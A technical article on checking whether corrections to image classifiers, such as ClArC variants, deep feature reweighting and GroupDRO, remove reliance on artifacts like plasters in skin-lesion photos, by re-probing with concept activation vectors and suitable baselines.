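# Re-probing a corrected neural network with concept activation vectors

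## Artifacts, concept activation vectors and ways of correcting a network

A neural network that classifies images learns its decision rule from labelled examples. If an irrelevant feature accompanies one class in the training images, the network can score well by relying on that feature, and so learn a rule its developers didn't want. Developers can correct the network after training, but they then need to check whether the correction worked. One such check is re-probing, in which they train a small new classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the corrected network computes internally and measure how well the probe distinguishes images with the irrelevant feature from images without it.

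Skin-lesion diagnosis is a well-studied case. ISIC 2019 is a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, each with a diagnosis. Some show a coloured sticking plaster beside the lesion, and all of these belong to the largest class, melanocytic nevus, an ordinary benign mole. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) took VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and trained it further on ISIC 2019. It classified 82.15% of held-out images correctly. This accuracy cannot show whether the network relies on plasters, because the held-out images come from the same collection, where plasters appear only beside moles. A network that relies on plasters may classify a patient's melanoma as benign if there is a plaster next to it.

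An artifact is a feature of the input that is irrelevant to the task but correlated with a class in the training data. The plaster is one, and Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, found that networks trained on ISIC 2019 also used rulers and skin-marker ink. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an artifact. A network trained on data with an artifact does not always learn a shortcut. In a set of handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured a fifth of the images of one digit before training, and repeated this for each digit. All the resulting networks scored about 99% on ordinary test images, but when every test image was coloured, some lost little accuracy and others fell to about 10%.

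Pahde and colleagues estimated the size of the plaster shortcut by cutting plasters out of some photographs and pasting them onto test images. The accuracy of their VGG-16 fell from 80.1% to 71.5%, and that of two other common architectures, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, fell by five to seven points. The shortcut may not explain all of the drop, since a pasted plaster can cover the lesion.

### Layers and activations

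A network computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The activations of a chosen layer are the vector of numbers $\mathbf{a}(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m$ that it computes for an input $x$, where $m$ is the number of units in the layer. A cut after that layer splits the network in two:

$$f(x) = \tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)).$$

The backbone is the part of the network that computes $\mathbf{a}$, and the head $\tilde f$ is the part that turns these activations into a prediction. The developer chooses where to split the network. Some correction methods treat only the final linear layer as the head, while others split the network earlier and include several layers in the head. Early layers tend to respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, and later layers to more abstract things such as a plaster.

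### Two ways of computing a concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, to describe a network's internal state in terms that people use, such as "striped". An analyst collects images that show the concept and images that do not, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane, pointing towards the concept. The images need not come from the training data, and in some of the experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. For the plaster, the two sets would be photographs of moles with a plaster and photographs of moles without one.

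A CAV that comes from a classifier's weights in this way is a filter CAV. Let $t_i = +1$ for an image with the plaster and $t_i = -1$ for a clean one. A linear support vector machine, the most common choice, finds

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{filt}} = \mathbf{w}, \quad \text{where } (\mathbf{w}, b) \text{ minimise } \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x_i) + b)\bigr).$$

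The sum penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it, and the constant $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression is much the same but replaces the maximum with $\log(1 + e^{-t_i(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x_i)+b)})$.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern CAV, which other papers call the signal CAV. It uses the covariance between activations and labels:

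$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf{a}(x), t]}{\operatorname{var}[t]} = \frac{\sum_i (\mathbf{a}(x_i) - \bar{\mathbf{a}})(t_i - \bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

With only two labels, this is the mean activation of the plaster images minus that of the clean ones, up to a constant factor. It has no settings to tune.

The filter CAV is the direction that best separates the two sets. The pattern CAV estimates how the activations change when a plaster appears. A made-up layer with two units shows why these can differ. Suppose unit 1 responds to the sum of the plaster and the redness of the skin, and unit 2 responds to redness alone. A plaster raises unit 1 by one and leaves unit 2 unchanged, so the pattern CAV is $(1, 0)$. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the redness and leaves only the plaster, so the filter CAV points along $(1, -1)$ and gives unit 2 as much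 weight as unit 1, even though unit 2 does not respond to the plaster.

Real layers behave similarly. Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, which gave them pairs of images that differed only in the timestamp and therefore a known true direction. The pattern CAV lay closer to that direction than the filter CAV did at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, though the filter CAV separated the images with and without timestamps better. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured the gap with other inserted artifacts. On a scale where 100% means the same direction as the average true change, their pattern CAVs scored above 90% and the CAVs from regression-type classifiers below 60%. Both tests used artificial artifacts, whereas a natural plaster varies in colour, size and position and has no single true direction to compare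 against.

### The AUC and the TCAV score

The dot product of an image's activations with a CAV, $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}(x)$, should be high for images with the artifact. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that this number is higher for a randomly drawn artifact image than for a randomly drawn clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It requires no threshold. Pahde and colleagues use it to measure separability, which is how well a given kind of probe tells artifact images from clean ones using a layer's activations. In the two-unit layer, the filter CAV has an AUC of 1. If redness varies from image to image with a standard deviation of one, the pattern CAV reaches only about 0.76, because redness adds variation to unit 1.

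The AUC depends only on the activations. Kim and colleagues built their TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") to capture what the head does with them. For class $k$, with output $\tilde f_k$, they take the derivative of the output along the CAV,

$$S_k(x) = \nabla \tilde f_k(\mathbf{a}(x)) \cdot \mathbf{h},$$

which is positive if a small step along the CAV raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it is positive. Kim and colleagues count over the images of class $k$, while Pahde and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues count over the images that contain the artifact. An insensitive model should give about 0.5, with the derivative as often slightly positive as slightly negative. Because any two sets of images yield some CAV, even sets with no concept in common, Kim and colleagues recompute the CAV against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and accept a concept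 only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so a network whose output rises by a negligible amount on every image scores 1, which is a problem when testing corrected networks. The score also inherits any error in the CAV. Suppose the head of the two-unit network uses only unit 2. A plaster cannot change its output, and the derivative along the pattern CAV is correctly zero. The derivative along the filter CAV is negative for every image, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that plasters count against the class. Pahde and colleagues got this result in a similar simulation. They built a linear classifier that ignored an artifact, then rotated the direction of the unrelated variation. The sensitivity along the pattern CAV was zero at every angle, while the sensitivity along the filter CAV changed with the angle.

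A more direct test is to add the CAV to the activations and watch how the prediction changes. Anders and colleagues did this with the plaster direction at three depths in their skin-lesion network. At layer 10 of the convolutional part, the average probability for the correct class dropped from 0.97 to 0.11 and that for the mole class rose from 0.51 to 0.94, as expected if the network treated plasters as evidence of a mole. At the raw pixels, the probability of the mole class dropped to zero as well, so the vector computed there probably did not represent plasters. They had no test labels, so they ran these measurements on the training images, which inflates the starting figure of 0.97.

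### Five corrections

Anders and colleagues proposed two corrections that edit the activations along a CAV. With a CAV $\mathbf{h}$ of length one, both use the same formula,

$$\mathbf{a}'(x) = \mathbf{a}(x) + \bigl(\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{a}(x))\bigr)\,\mathbf{h},$$

which sets the activations to a fixed value along $\mathbf{h}$ and leaves every direction at right angles to it alone. The methods differ in the reference point $\mathbf{z}$ and in when the edit happens.

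In A-ClArC (augmentative class artifact compensation), $\mathbf{z}$ is the mean activation of the artifact images. The developer continues training for a few epochs and applies the edit to a random share of images from every class, so that the plaster direction no longer predicts any one class. Only the layers after the edit are trained, because the CAV would no longer represent the artifact if earlier layers changed. In *Reveal to Revise*, where only the last dense layers were trainable, A-ClArC gave VGG-16 a small gain in accuracy on images with pasted plasters, from 71.5% to 73.1%, but accuracy on the original images fell from 80.1% to 78.4%.

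P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) needs no further training. Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the mean activation of the clean images, and the edit becomes a permanent step in the network, applied to every image at test time. Anders and colleagues describe this as suppressing the artifact rather than unlearning it, because the weights do not change. The method assumes that all other useful information is orthogonal to the CAV, which can be badly wrong. When Dreyer and colleagues applied P-ClArC to an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ISIC images with an inserted artifact, accuracy on clean images fell from 84.2% to 19.7%, though VGG-16 lost only about one point.

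Dreyer and colleagues introduced RR-ClArC ("right reason") to act on the output instead of the activations. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$L_{\text{RR}}(x) = \bigl(\nabla \tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)) \cdot \mathbf{h}\bigr)^2,$$

which is the square of the derivative inside the TCAV score. Fine-tuning pushes it towards zero while the layers up to the CAV stay fixed. The developer can apply the penalty to one class alone: a network can stop treating a timestamp as evidence of one kind of fish and go on using similar digits to recognise a clock. Much depends on the CAV. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for plasters and measured how much of the prediction a pixel-attribution method assigned to the plaster. The share fell from 0.51 to 0.31 with a pattern CAV, and only to 0.46 with the CAV of a support vector machine. In ResNet-18 it stayed at 0.26 whichever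 CAV they used, apparently because that network had relied little on plasters to begin with.

The remaining two corrections use no CAV. They require labels that sort images into groups, one for each combination of class and artifact, and people judge them by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The developer trains the network normally, discards the last linear layer, and fits a new one by logistic regression on a small set in which all groups are equally large. Their best-known test set is Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the artifact. Ordinary training gave 98.1% accuracy on average and 74.9% on the worst group. DFR raised worst-group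 accuracy to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy to 94.2%.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network for its worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and GroupDRO aims at

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\bigl[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $g$ runs over the groups and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. In practice, as Kirichenko and colleagues describe it, the method optimises a softened version of this by giving more weight during training to whichever groups are doing worst. They report 91.4% for its worst group on Waterbirds, close to DFR. It needs group labels for the training images, and a developer may have to train the network several times over to find good settings.

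ISIC 2019 has no images of melanoma with a plaster, so DFR and GroupDRO cannot balance or upweight that group. The CAV methods avoid this problem. To use DFR or GroupDRO, a developer would first have to make such images, for instance by pasting plasters into melanoma images.

### Presence and use

After any of these corrections, a validator can ask whether the activations still encode the plaster and whether the classifier's output still depends on it. To test the first, the validator re-probes the corrected network by training a new plaster CAV on its activations and computing the CAV's AUC on held-out images. Accuracy on images with pasted plasters, worst-group accuracy and, with the reservations above, the TCAV score provide evidence about the second. The two answers can differ even in the two-unit network. If its head uses only unit 2, a plaster cannot change the output, but the filter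 CAV still separates plaster images from clean ones with an AUC of 1.

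## How the re-probing check is run

Re-probing compares the original network with the corrected one on the same photographs of moles, with and without plasters. The validator sets aside some photographs of each kind for the final scoring and then takes five steps.

1. Choose a layer and the exact point at which to read its activations. If the correction added a step to the network, choose whether to read before or after it.
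2. Run the same photographs through both networks and store the activations at that point.
3. Fit a new plaster CAV to each network's activations, with the same photographs, the same kind of probe and the same way of choosing the probe's settings.
4. Compute the AUC of each new CAV on the photographs set aside at the start.
5. Report both scores and the difference between them, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

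Where the activations are read matters most for corrections like P-ClArC, which edit the activations before they reach the head. At layers before the edit, the corrected network computes exactly what the original did, so the AUC cannot change however well the correction works. The AUC can fall only if the validator reads the activations after the edit, which are the ones the head receives.

Some corrections make the edit conditional. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) applies P-ClArC only when the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, only when a separate classifier detects the artifact, or only when both hold. The validator should leave the condition switched on, so that each photograph is treated as it would be in use. The detector can itself be a CAV. The method then needs the plaster to be easy to find before the edit, so a high score there doesn't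 count against it.

For each of its $m$ filters, a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. Dreyer and colleagues store only the largest number in each grid, which gives a vector of length $m$. Averaging each grid would dilute the signal of a small plaster in one corner, so a validator who switched methods between networks could change the score without any change in what the network encodes. Dreyer and colleagues also fit their CAVs using only images from the biased class. If the plaster photographs were all moles and the clean ones came from every diagnosis, a probe could score well by recognising moles.

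In the third step, the validator uses the same procedure to choose the settings for both networks. The chosen values may differ, because fine-tuning can change the scale of the activations, and the same penalty constant $\eta$ in a support vector machine then has a different effect. Dreyer and colleagues tried eleven values, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$, for each of their regression-type probes. A validator can repeat such a search for each network on photographs kept apart from the final test set. A filter CAV is the natural choice because the validator wants to know how well the two sets separate. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) also used filter CAVs to find artifact images in medical datasets.

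Their experiment is also a good model for the scoring step. They projected unseen test images onto the CAV and measured how highly the artifact images ranked, using the AUC and average precision, which, unlike the AUC, depends on how rare the artifact images are. They then looked at images with extreme scores. Among the skin photographs without a ruler label, those near the 99th percentile contained rulers, and high-scoring chest X-rays without a pacemaker label contained pacemakers. Such labelling errors matter when the AUC is close to 1. If 2% of the "clean" photographs contain a plaster, even a perfect probe has an AUC of only about 0.99, because it ranks those photographs level with the ones labelled as containing a plaster.

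The last step requires an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. Both scores come from the same photographs, so their errors tend to be correlated. The validator should therefore resample the photographs and recompute the difference each time. A control with shuffled labels helps show whether the probe would find a difference between any two sets.

### The old vector, the new vector and the angle between them

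The developer usually has a plaster CAV already, from the original network, and may have used it to make the correction. This makes three different quantities easy to confuse. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the CAV from the original network, $\mathbf{a}'$ the activations of the corrected network, and $\mathbf{h}'$ the new CAV fitted to them. The validator could compute

- the AUC of $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a}'(x)$, the old vector on the new activations;
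- the AUC of $\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{a}'(x)$, the new vector on the new activations;
- the cosine $\dfrac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{h}'}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}'\rVert}$, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Only the second measures separability in the corrected network. The small made-up layer from before shows how far the three can differ. Unit 1 responded to the plaster plus the redness of the skin, unit 2 to redness alone, and the filter CAV was $(1, -1)$. Add a third unit that does nothing in the original network, so that the CAV becomes $(1, -1, 0)$. Suppose fine-tuning moves the plaster signal into the third unit and leaves units 1 and 2 both responding to redness alone. The old vector then gives zero for every photograph, so its AUC drops from 1 to 0.5. A new vector, $(0, 0, 1)$, separates the photographs perfectly, as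 the old vector did before fine-tuning. The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.

The AUC can also fall while the direction stays the same. Suppose instead that fine-tuning leaves the plaster signal in unit 1 but adds random variation to that unit, with a standard deviation of one. The best direction is still $(1, -1, 0)$, so the cosine is 1, but the AUC falls to about 0.76. A validator can't infer separability from the cosine, because it measures whether the direction has moved.

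The cosine is hard to interpret even as a measure of how far a CAV has moved. Bareeva and colleagues inserted a green box into some computer-generated pictures of birds, then compared CAVs from a ResNet-18 with the true change in activations when the box appears. With matched pairs of pictures, the pattern CAV had a cosine of 0.82 with the true change and the filter CAV 0.10. With ordinary pictures from the dataset, the figures were 0.56 and 0.04. The choice of pictures and the type of CAV therefore changed the direction even though the network stayed the same. To interpret a cosine between old and new vectors, a validator would first need to know the cosine between two vectors fitted to the original network on different sets of pictures.

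The old vector is most misleading when the correction has used it as a training target. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, published a rare direct comparison. They worked with ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are reversed at test time. Their small network had learned the colours and scored 0% on the reversed digits. To correct it, they fine-tuned it with an extra term, the concept loss:

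$$L_C(x) = \bigl\lvert \cos\bigl(\nabla L(\mathbf{a}(x)),\, \mathbf{h}\bigr) \bigr\rvert,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, with respect to the layer's activations, of a loss that measures how far an image lies from typical examples of its class. The term is small when moving along the colour CAV would barely change the loss. It resembles the RR-ClArC penalty, but it uses the angle and ignores the length of the gradient.

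Gupta and colleagues kept the CAV fixed in most of their experiments, but in an appendix they recomputed it at regular intervals. The concept loss started at 105.98 and fell to 9.51 by iteration 199. When they then refitted the CAV, the loss jumped to 20.61 before falling again. Training had therefore removed 91% of the initial loss as measured with the old vector, but 81% as measured with the new one. It had minimised the network's sensitivity to the old vector, so measuring with that vector gave the most favourable result.

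Gupta and colleagues attribute the jump to the sudden change of objective and correctly stress that the loss stayed far below its starting value. Accuracy differed by less than 0.3% between keeping the CAV fixed and updating it, so in this case the lower loss with a fixed CAV did not hide a worse classifier. However, the experiment is limited as evidence about re-probing. The concept loss measures sensitivity, and the AUC of a new vector might have behaved differently. A single cosine can't exceed 1, so the plotted values must include some scaling or summing that the paper doesn't explain, and only their proportions are informative. The jump may also include ordinary variation from refitting. Gupta and colleagues took their CAV from a large pretrained network, the teacher, and translated it into the small network's activations using another small network, which they retrained at each update.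 They did not refit the CAV on an unchanged network to see how much the loss would move anyway.

Their method also discards any CAV whose classifier is less than about 70% accurate at telling the concept from other images. This is not re-probing, because the classifier learns from the teacher's translated activations. Its accuracy therefore reflects what the teacher encodes, not what remains in the corrected network.

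### Three networks to compare against

An AUC of 0.96 after correction is hard to interpret by itself. Chance is a poor baseline because plasters are conspicuous, and almost any network that processes colour will encode some information about them. The validator needs to know what other networks would score with the same photographs and probe.

The original network is the baseline. If the correction involved further training, the fairest baseline is the original network after the same training without the correction, since extra training alone may alter the activations. For their accuracy comparison, Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned an uncorrected "Vanilla" network for the same ten epochs as the corrected ones, and did the same before applying P-ClArC.

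The second reference is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its AUC estimates how much of the separability comes from the images and the architecture alone, which should depend heavily on the artifact. In one experiment, Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays by moving every pixel 30% of the way to white, which even random filters would register. In another, they hid a text message in the last two or three bits of each pixel value. This changes a value by at most 7 out of 255, so a probe on an untrained network would probably detect it poorly. If the original network scores no higher than the untrained one, training did not make the artifact easier to detect, and a high score is not evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

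Instead of starting from random weights, however, most networks in these studies were already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, including adhesive plasters. A network may therefore be good at detecting plasters before it has seen any skin lesions. For such networks, the validator should also score the ImageNet version, because a correction that only undoes what the network learned from the skin photographs would leave that ability in place.

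The third reference is a network trained on data in which plasters are equally common in every diagnosis. Plasters don't help this network predict the diagnosis, so its score is a reasonable target for a correction. That score may still be far above 0.5, because the colour and edge detectors that help classify lesions also respond to plasters.

Deleting the plaster photographs from the training set would not produce this network, because a network that has never seen the artifact differs from one that has seen it often and learned that it is useless. Gupta and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this from replacing their large teacher with small ones trained on digits. With a teacher for which colour matched the digit in only 5% of cases, the corrected network reached 40.5% on the reversed colours. With a teacher trained on ordinary grey digits it reached 23.6%, below the 27.0% it reached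 with no teacher. They think the grey teacher failed because it had never seen colour. These are accuracies of the corrected network rather than separability scores, but they suggest that the way a network encodes an artifact depends on whether the artifact appeared in training.

The third reference requires balanced data, and a developer who had such data could train on it instead of correcting a network. For natural artifacts, the developer would have to create the balance by pasting plasters into the melanoma images, and pasted plasters may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. An imperfect dataset may still be enough, because the reference network only needs to show how a network of this kind encodes plasters when they carry no information, and doesn't need to be good enough for patients. Researchers who insert the artifact themselves can build the balanced dataset easily. Their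 main burden is training, which they should repeat from several random starting points because the scores will vary.

The following example shows how much the third reference can matter. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Network | AUC of a newly fitted plaster CAV | AUC of the original network's CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Corrected | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Trained with plasters unrelated to diagnosis | 0.95 | not meaningful |
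| Untrained | 0.85 | not meaningful |

The last column has no entries for the reference networks because their units don't correspond to the original network's units. A developer who reported only the old vector would claim a dramatic fall, from 0.99 to 0.70. One who refitted the vector and compared it with chance would be disappointed, because 0.03 is only 6% of the distance from 0.99 to 0.5. With the third network as the floor, the share of the possible fall is

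$$\frac{0.99 - 0.96}{0.99 - 0.95} = 0.75.$$

The correction produced a fall of 0.03, which is three quarters of the fall that could be expected. If the third network had scored 0.70, the same fall would have been about a tenth of what could be expected, and the validator would have concluded that most of the extra separability was still there.

The 75% is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is only 0.04. The share would be 60% if the third network's true score were 0.94, and 100% if it were 0.96. The share also depends on the scale. If the projections of both sets of photographs follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUC corresponds to a distance between their means of $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$ standard deviations, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The scores of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.95 then become distances of 3.29, 2.48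 and 2.33, and the share becomes 84%. A validator should therefore publish the scores alongside any percentage.

### What correction papers report

Papers that propose or compare corrections seldom include this check. The main results in Dreyer and colleagues' paper on RR-ClArC are accuracy with and without the artifact, TCAV scores, and heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the prediction. When the artifact was a message hidden in ISIC photographs, for example, RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on images with the artifact from 34.9% to 57.0% and moved its TCAV score from 0.84 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected of a network insensitive to the artifact.

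These all measure how much the network uses the concept, and they have problems too. In ResNet-18, the same correction reduced the average size of the derivative from 8.19 to 0.11 in the paper's units, according to an appendix. The TCAV score ignores that size, and it was 0.76 after correction, which on its own suggests that the network still relied on the hidden message. Gupta and colleagues' uncorrected ColorMNIST network scored 0% when the colours were reversed, yet its TCAV score for colour was 0.52. After correction the score was 0.21. They present this as a reduction in sensitivity, but if 0.5 marks an insensitive network, the uncorrected network looks less sensitive to colour than the corrected one.

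Later papers add similar measures. Bareeva and colleagues report accuracy, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and artifact relevance, the share of a prediction that a pixel-attribution method assigns to the artifact's region. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues report the same measures but come closer to testing separability. They grouped training images by the explanations of VGG-16's predictions, and the plaster images formed an isolated cluster. After they corrected the network by penalising its attention to the plaster's pixels, the cluster dissipated and the share of relevance on plasters fell from 35.0% to 16.8%. However, the explanations start from the network's output and work backwards, so the cluster could disappear because the head stopped using plasters, even if the activations separated plaster images as well as before.

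*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* comes even closer to a re-probing check. Pahde and colleagues fitted CAVs at several layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and measured their AUC on unseen images, as the check requires, but they did this on the uncorrected networks. For the corrected networks, they report accuracy, artifact relevance and the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5. Repeating the CAV experiment on the corrected networks would have been a re-probing check.

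None of these five papers reports the separability of a refitted vector among its main results. This may be partly because several of these corrections, including RR-ClArC, do not change the layer where the developer fitted the CAV, so re-probing there would give exactly the original AUC. The evaluation of BiasFlow, another debiasing method, does include a probe for the artifact attribute.

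## Which layers can change, and how the score varies with depth

A newly fitted plaster CAV can score differently after a correction only at layers whose activations the correction changed. A validator can usually identify these layers before fitting any probe. For RR-ClArC, Dreyer and colleagues freeze every layer up to and including the one with the CAV, so re-probing there gives the old score even if the classifier now does much better on images with plasters. Deep feature reweighting replaces only the last linear layer, so it leaves the score unchanged at every hidden layer.

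| Correction | Cannot change | Changes by construction | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR-ClArC | Every layer up to and including the one with the CAV | None | Later layers |
| A-ClArC | Every layer up to the edit | None, because the edit applies only during fine-tuning | Later layers that the developer trains |
| P-ClArC | Every layer before the edit | The edited activations and everything the network computes from them | None, because there is no training |
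| Deep feature reweighting | Every hidden layer | None | None |
| GroupDRO | None | None | Every layer |

P-ClArC sets the activations along the old CAV to the same value for every image. The old CAV's AUC after the edit is therefore 0.5, whether or not the network ever relied on plasters. A new CAV may still detect plasters along other directions. Activations in layers after the edit also change because their input changes, even though their weights stay the same. If the developer fine-tunes the network before adding the edit, as Dreyer and colleagues did, the layers before the edit should match the fine-tuned network and may differ from the original.

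The later the layer a developer chooses for the CAV, the fewer layers are left to re-probe. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, two hidden dense layers and a dense output layer. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues applied RR-ClArC for plasters after the 12th convolutional layer, so the 13th and the two hidden dense layers were free to change. In ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 they applied it at the last convolutional layer. Only an activation function, an averaging step, the final linear layer and possibly a normalisation step come after that, so there is almost nothing left to re-probe. Dreyer and colleagues also used the last convolutional layer in all their networks, because they expected it to keep different concepts in separate directions.

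### Small differences at frozen layers

A frozen layer is a useful test of the procedure because the validator knows the right answer there. The simplest test, which needs no probe, is to run the same photographs through both networks and subtract the stored activations. The difference should be zero apart from rounding.

If the activations agree but the AUCs don't, the difference comes from the probe. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel et al., 2025) measured how much a CAV varies when the network stays the same. For each concept, 30 support vector machines were fitted to the activations of a ResNet-50, with the same concept images each time and a fresh sample of 60 random images. The average cosine between two vectors for the same concept was only 0.40. The variation came partly from the random images and partly from the non-deterministic solver. A validator can remove the first source by using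 the same random images for both networks, and the second by fixing the random seed or using a deterministic solver.

If the activations themselves differ at a supposedly frozen layer, a likely cause is batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 use but the original VGG-16 doesn't. It subtracts a mean from each unit and divides by a standard deviation. During training, it calculates these from the current batch of images and also updates running averages of them to use at test time. Freezing the weights doesn't stop these updates, so fine-tuning on a different mix of images can shift and rescale the units of a layer whose weights are all fixed.

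This side effect can change the AUC without changing what the layer encodes, and the size of the change depends on the CAV. Suppose the updated statistics multiply one unit by $\gamma$. Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression without a penalty then divides that unit's weight by $\gamma$. The two factors cancel, so every image keeps its projection and the AUC stays the same. The pattern CAV's entry for that unit is instead multiplied by $\gamma$, so the unit's contribution to the projection scales by $\gamma^2$.

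For example, suppose a plaster raises each of two units by one, and the units vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The pattern CAV has an AUC of about 0.67, which rises to 0.76 if the first unit doubles in scale. The best linear filter scores 0.77 in both cases. A validator can avoid this problem by recomputing the original network's running averages on the same images, or by dividing each unit by its largest value before fitting. Pahde and colleagues found that such scaling also brought filter CAVs closer to the true concept direction.

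### Measured profiles

Pahde and colleagues ran their layer-by-layer comparison of filter and pattern CAVs in VGG-16 on two datasets besides the timestamped ISIC 2019 images. In the first, a set of hand X-rays used to predict age, they brightened 20% of the images from one age group. The second, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds in ten classes. Each class has one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape, and the other parts are random. The concept here is a valid feature that the network must use, so it serves as a comparison for the artifacts.

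On all three datasets, the filter CAV separated the images better, and the pattern CAV lay closer to the true direction. Pahde and colleagues found the same trends after each block of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, and with three other kinds of linear classifier in place of the support vector machine. A validator who used a pattern CAV at one layer and a filter CAV at another could therefore create an apparent change in the score with depth. These results come from uncorrected networks, so they do not show how a correction changes the scores across layers.

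How the score varies with depth also depends on the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues compared plasters, rulers, inserted timestamps, the black circle that a microscope leaves around an image, pacemakers in chest X-rays, and brightened X-rays. CAVs near the network's output detected pacemakers, but CAVs at earlier layers did not. Pahde and colleagues took activations for rulers after the third of ResNet-50's four stages, and for pacemakers after VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer. They warn that a linear probe may not separate a given artifact perfectly at any layer.

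Some other artifacts become harder to separate with depth. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma in ISIC 2019. They fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, and for three possible artifacts: rulers, dark corners left by a circular aperture, and dark borders. The classifiers behind the artifact CAVs were 80–90% accurate, while those for the dermatological features reached only 60–75%, even with better-chosen negative examples. Accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in later layers, probably because these artifacts depend on where in the image they appear.

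In a plain network such as VGG-16, each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before. Information about a plaster can therefore be lost with depth but never added, though it can become easier for a linear probe to find. Early layers encode the edges that make up a pacemaker, for example, but no unit or simple combination of units there responds to the whole device. A bright plaster changes the colours in part of the image, and early filters respond to colours directly. Simple artifacts are therefore often separable in early layers whatever the classifier does with them, and a correction that trains only later layers can't change this.

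### What training does to the profile

*FastCAV* also provides evidence on how the score changes during training. Its method subtracts the mean activation of all images from the mean activation of the concept images. With $n_c$ concept images and $n_r$ others, this gives

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,(\boldsymbol{\mu}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_r),$$

which is the pattern CAV up to a constant factor. On ResNet-50 the calculation took 1.1 seconds on average and a support vector machine took 135. The mean-difference vector was also slightly more accurate, at 0.89 against 0.87, which seems to conflict with the better separation that Pahde and colleagues found for filter CAVs.

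The difference in setting may explain this. Schmalwasser and colleagues kept every position in the image, so each ResNet-50 layer gave about 340,000 numbers per image on average, and they used only 60 concept images and 60 random ones. A filter CAV does better by cancelling unrelated variation, which is hard to estimate from 120 images in so many dimensions. A validator with few plaster photographs may therefore find that the two kinds of CAV work about equally well.

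Because the method is fast, Schmalwasser and colleagues could follow a ResNet-50 through its training on ImageNet. After every epoch, they fitted CAVs for textures such as "striped" at the end of each of the four blocks, using 100 sets of random images. CAV accuracy rose as the network learned, and both it and the network's test accuracy jumped after tenfold drops in the learning rate. The early and middle blocks were more likely to learn textures than the last one. Schmalwasser and colleagues also ranked the concepts by the area under each one's accuracy curve over the epochs, which differs from the AUC used for separability. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

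These experiments used textures rather than artifacts, but they show that the training schedule can affect a probe's accuracy, which matters for corrections that involve fine-tuning. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues ended the original training at a hundredth of the initial learning rate, then applied RR-ClArC for ten epochs at a tenth of the initial rate. If CAV accuracy jumps when the rate falls, it may drop when the rate goes back up. Part of a fall in AUC at the trainable layers could then be due to the schedule rather than the penalty. The control for this is the uncorrected network trained for the same ten epochs.

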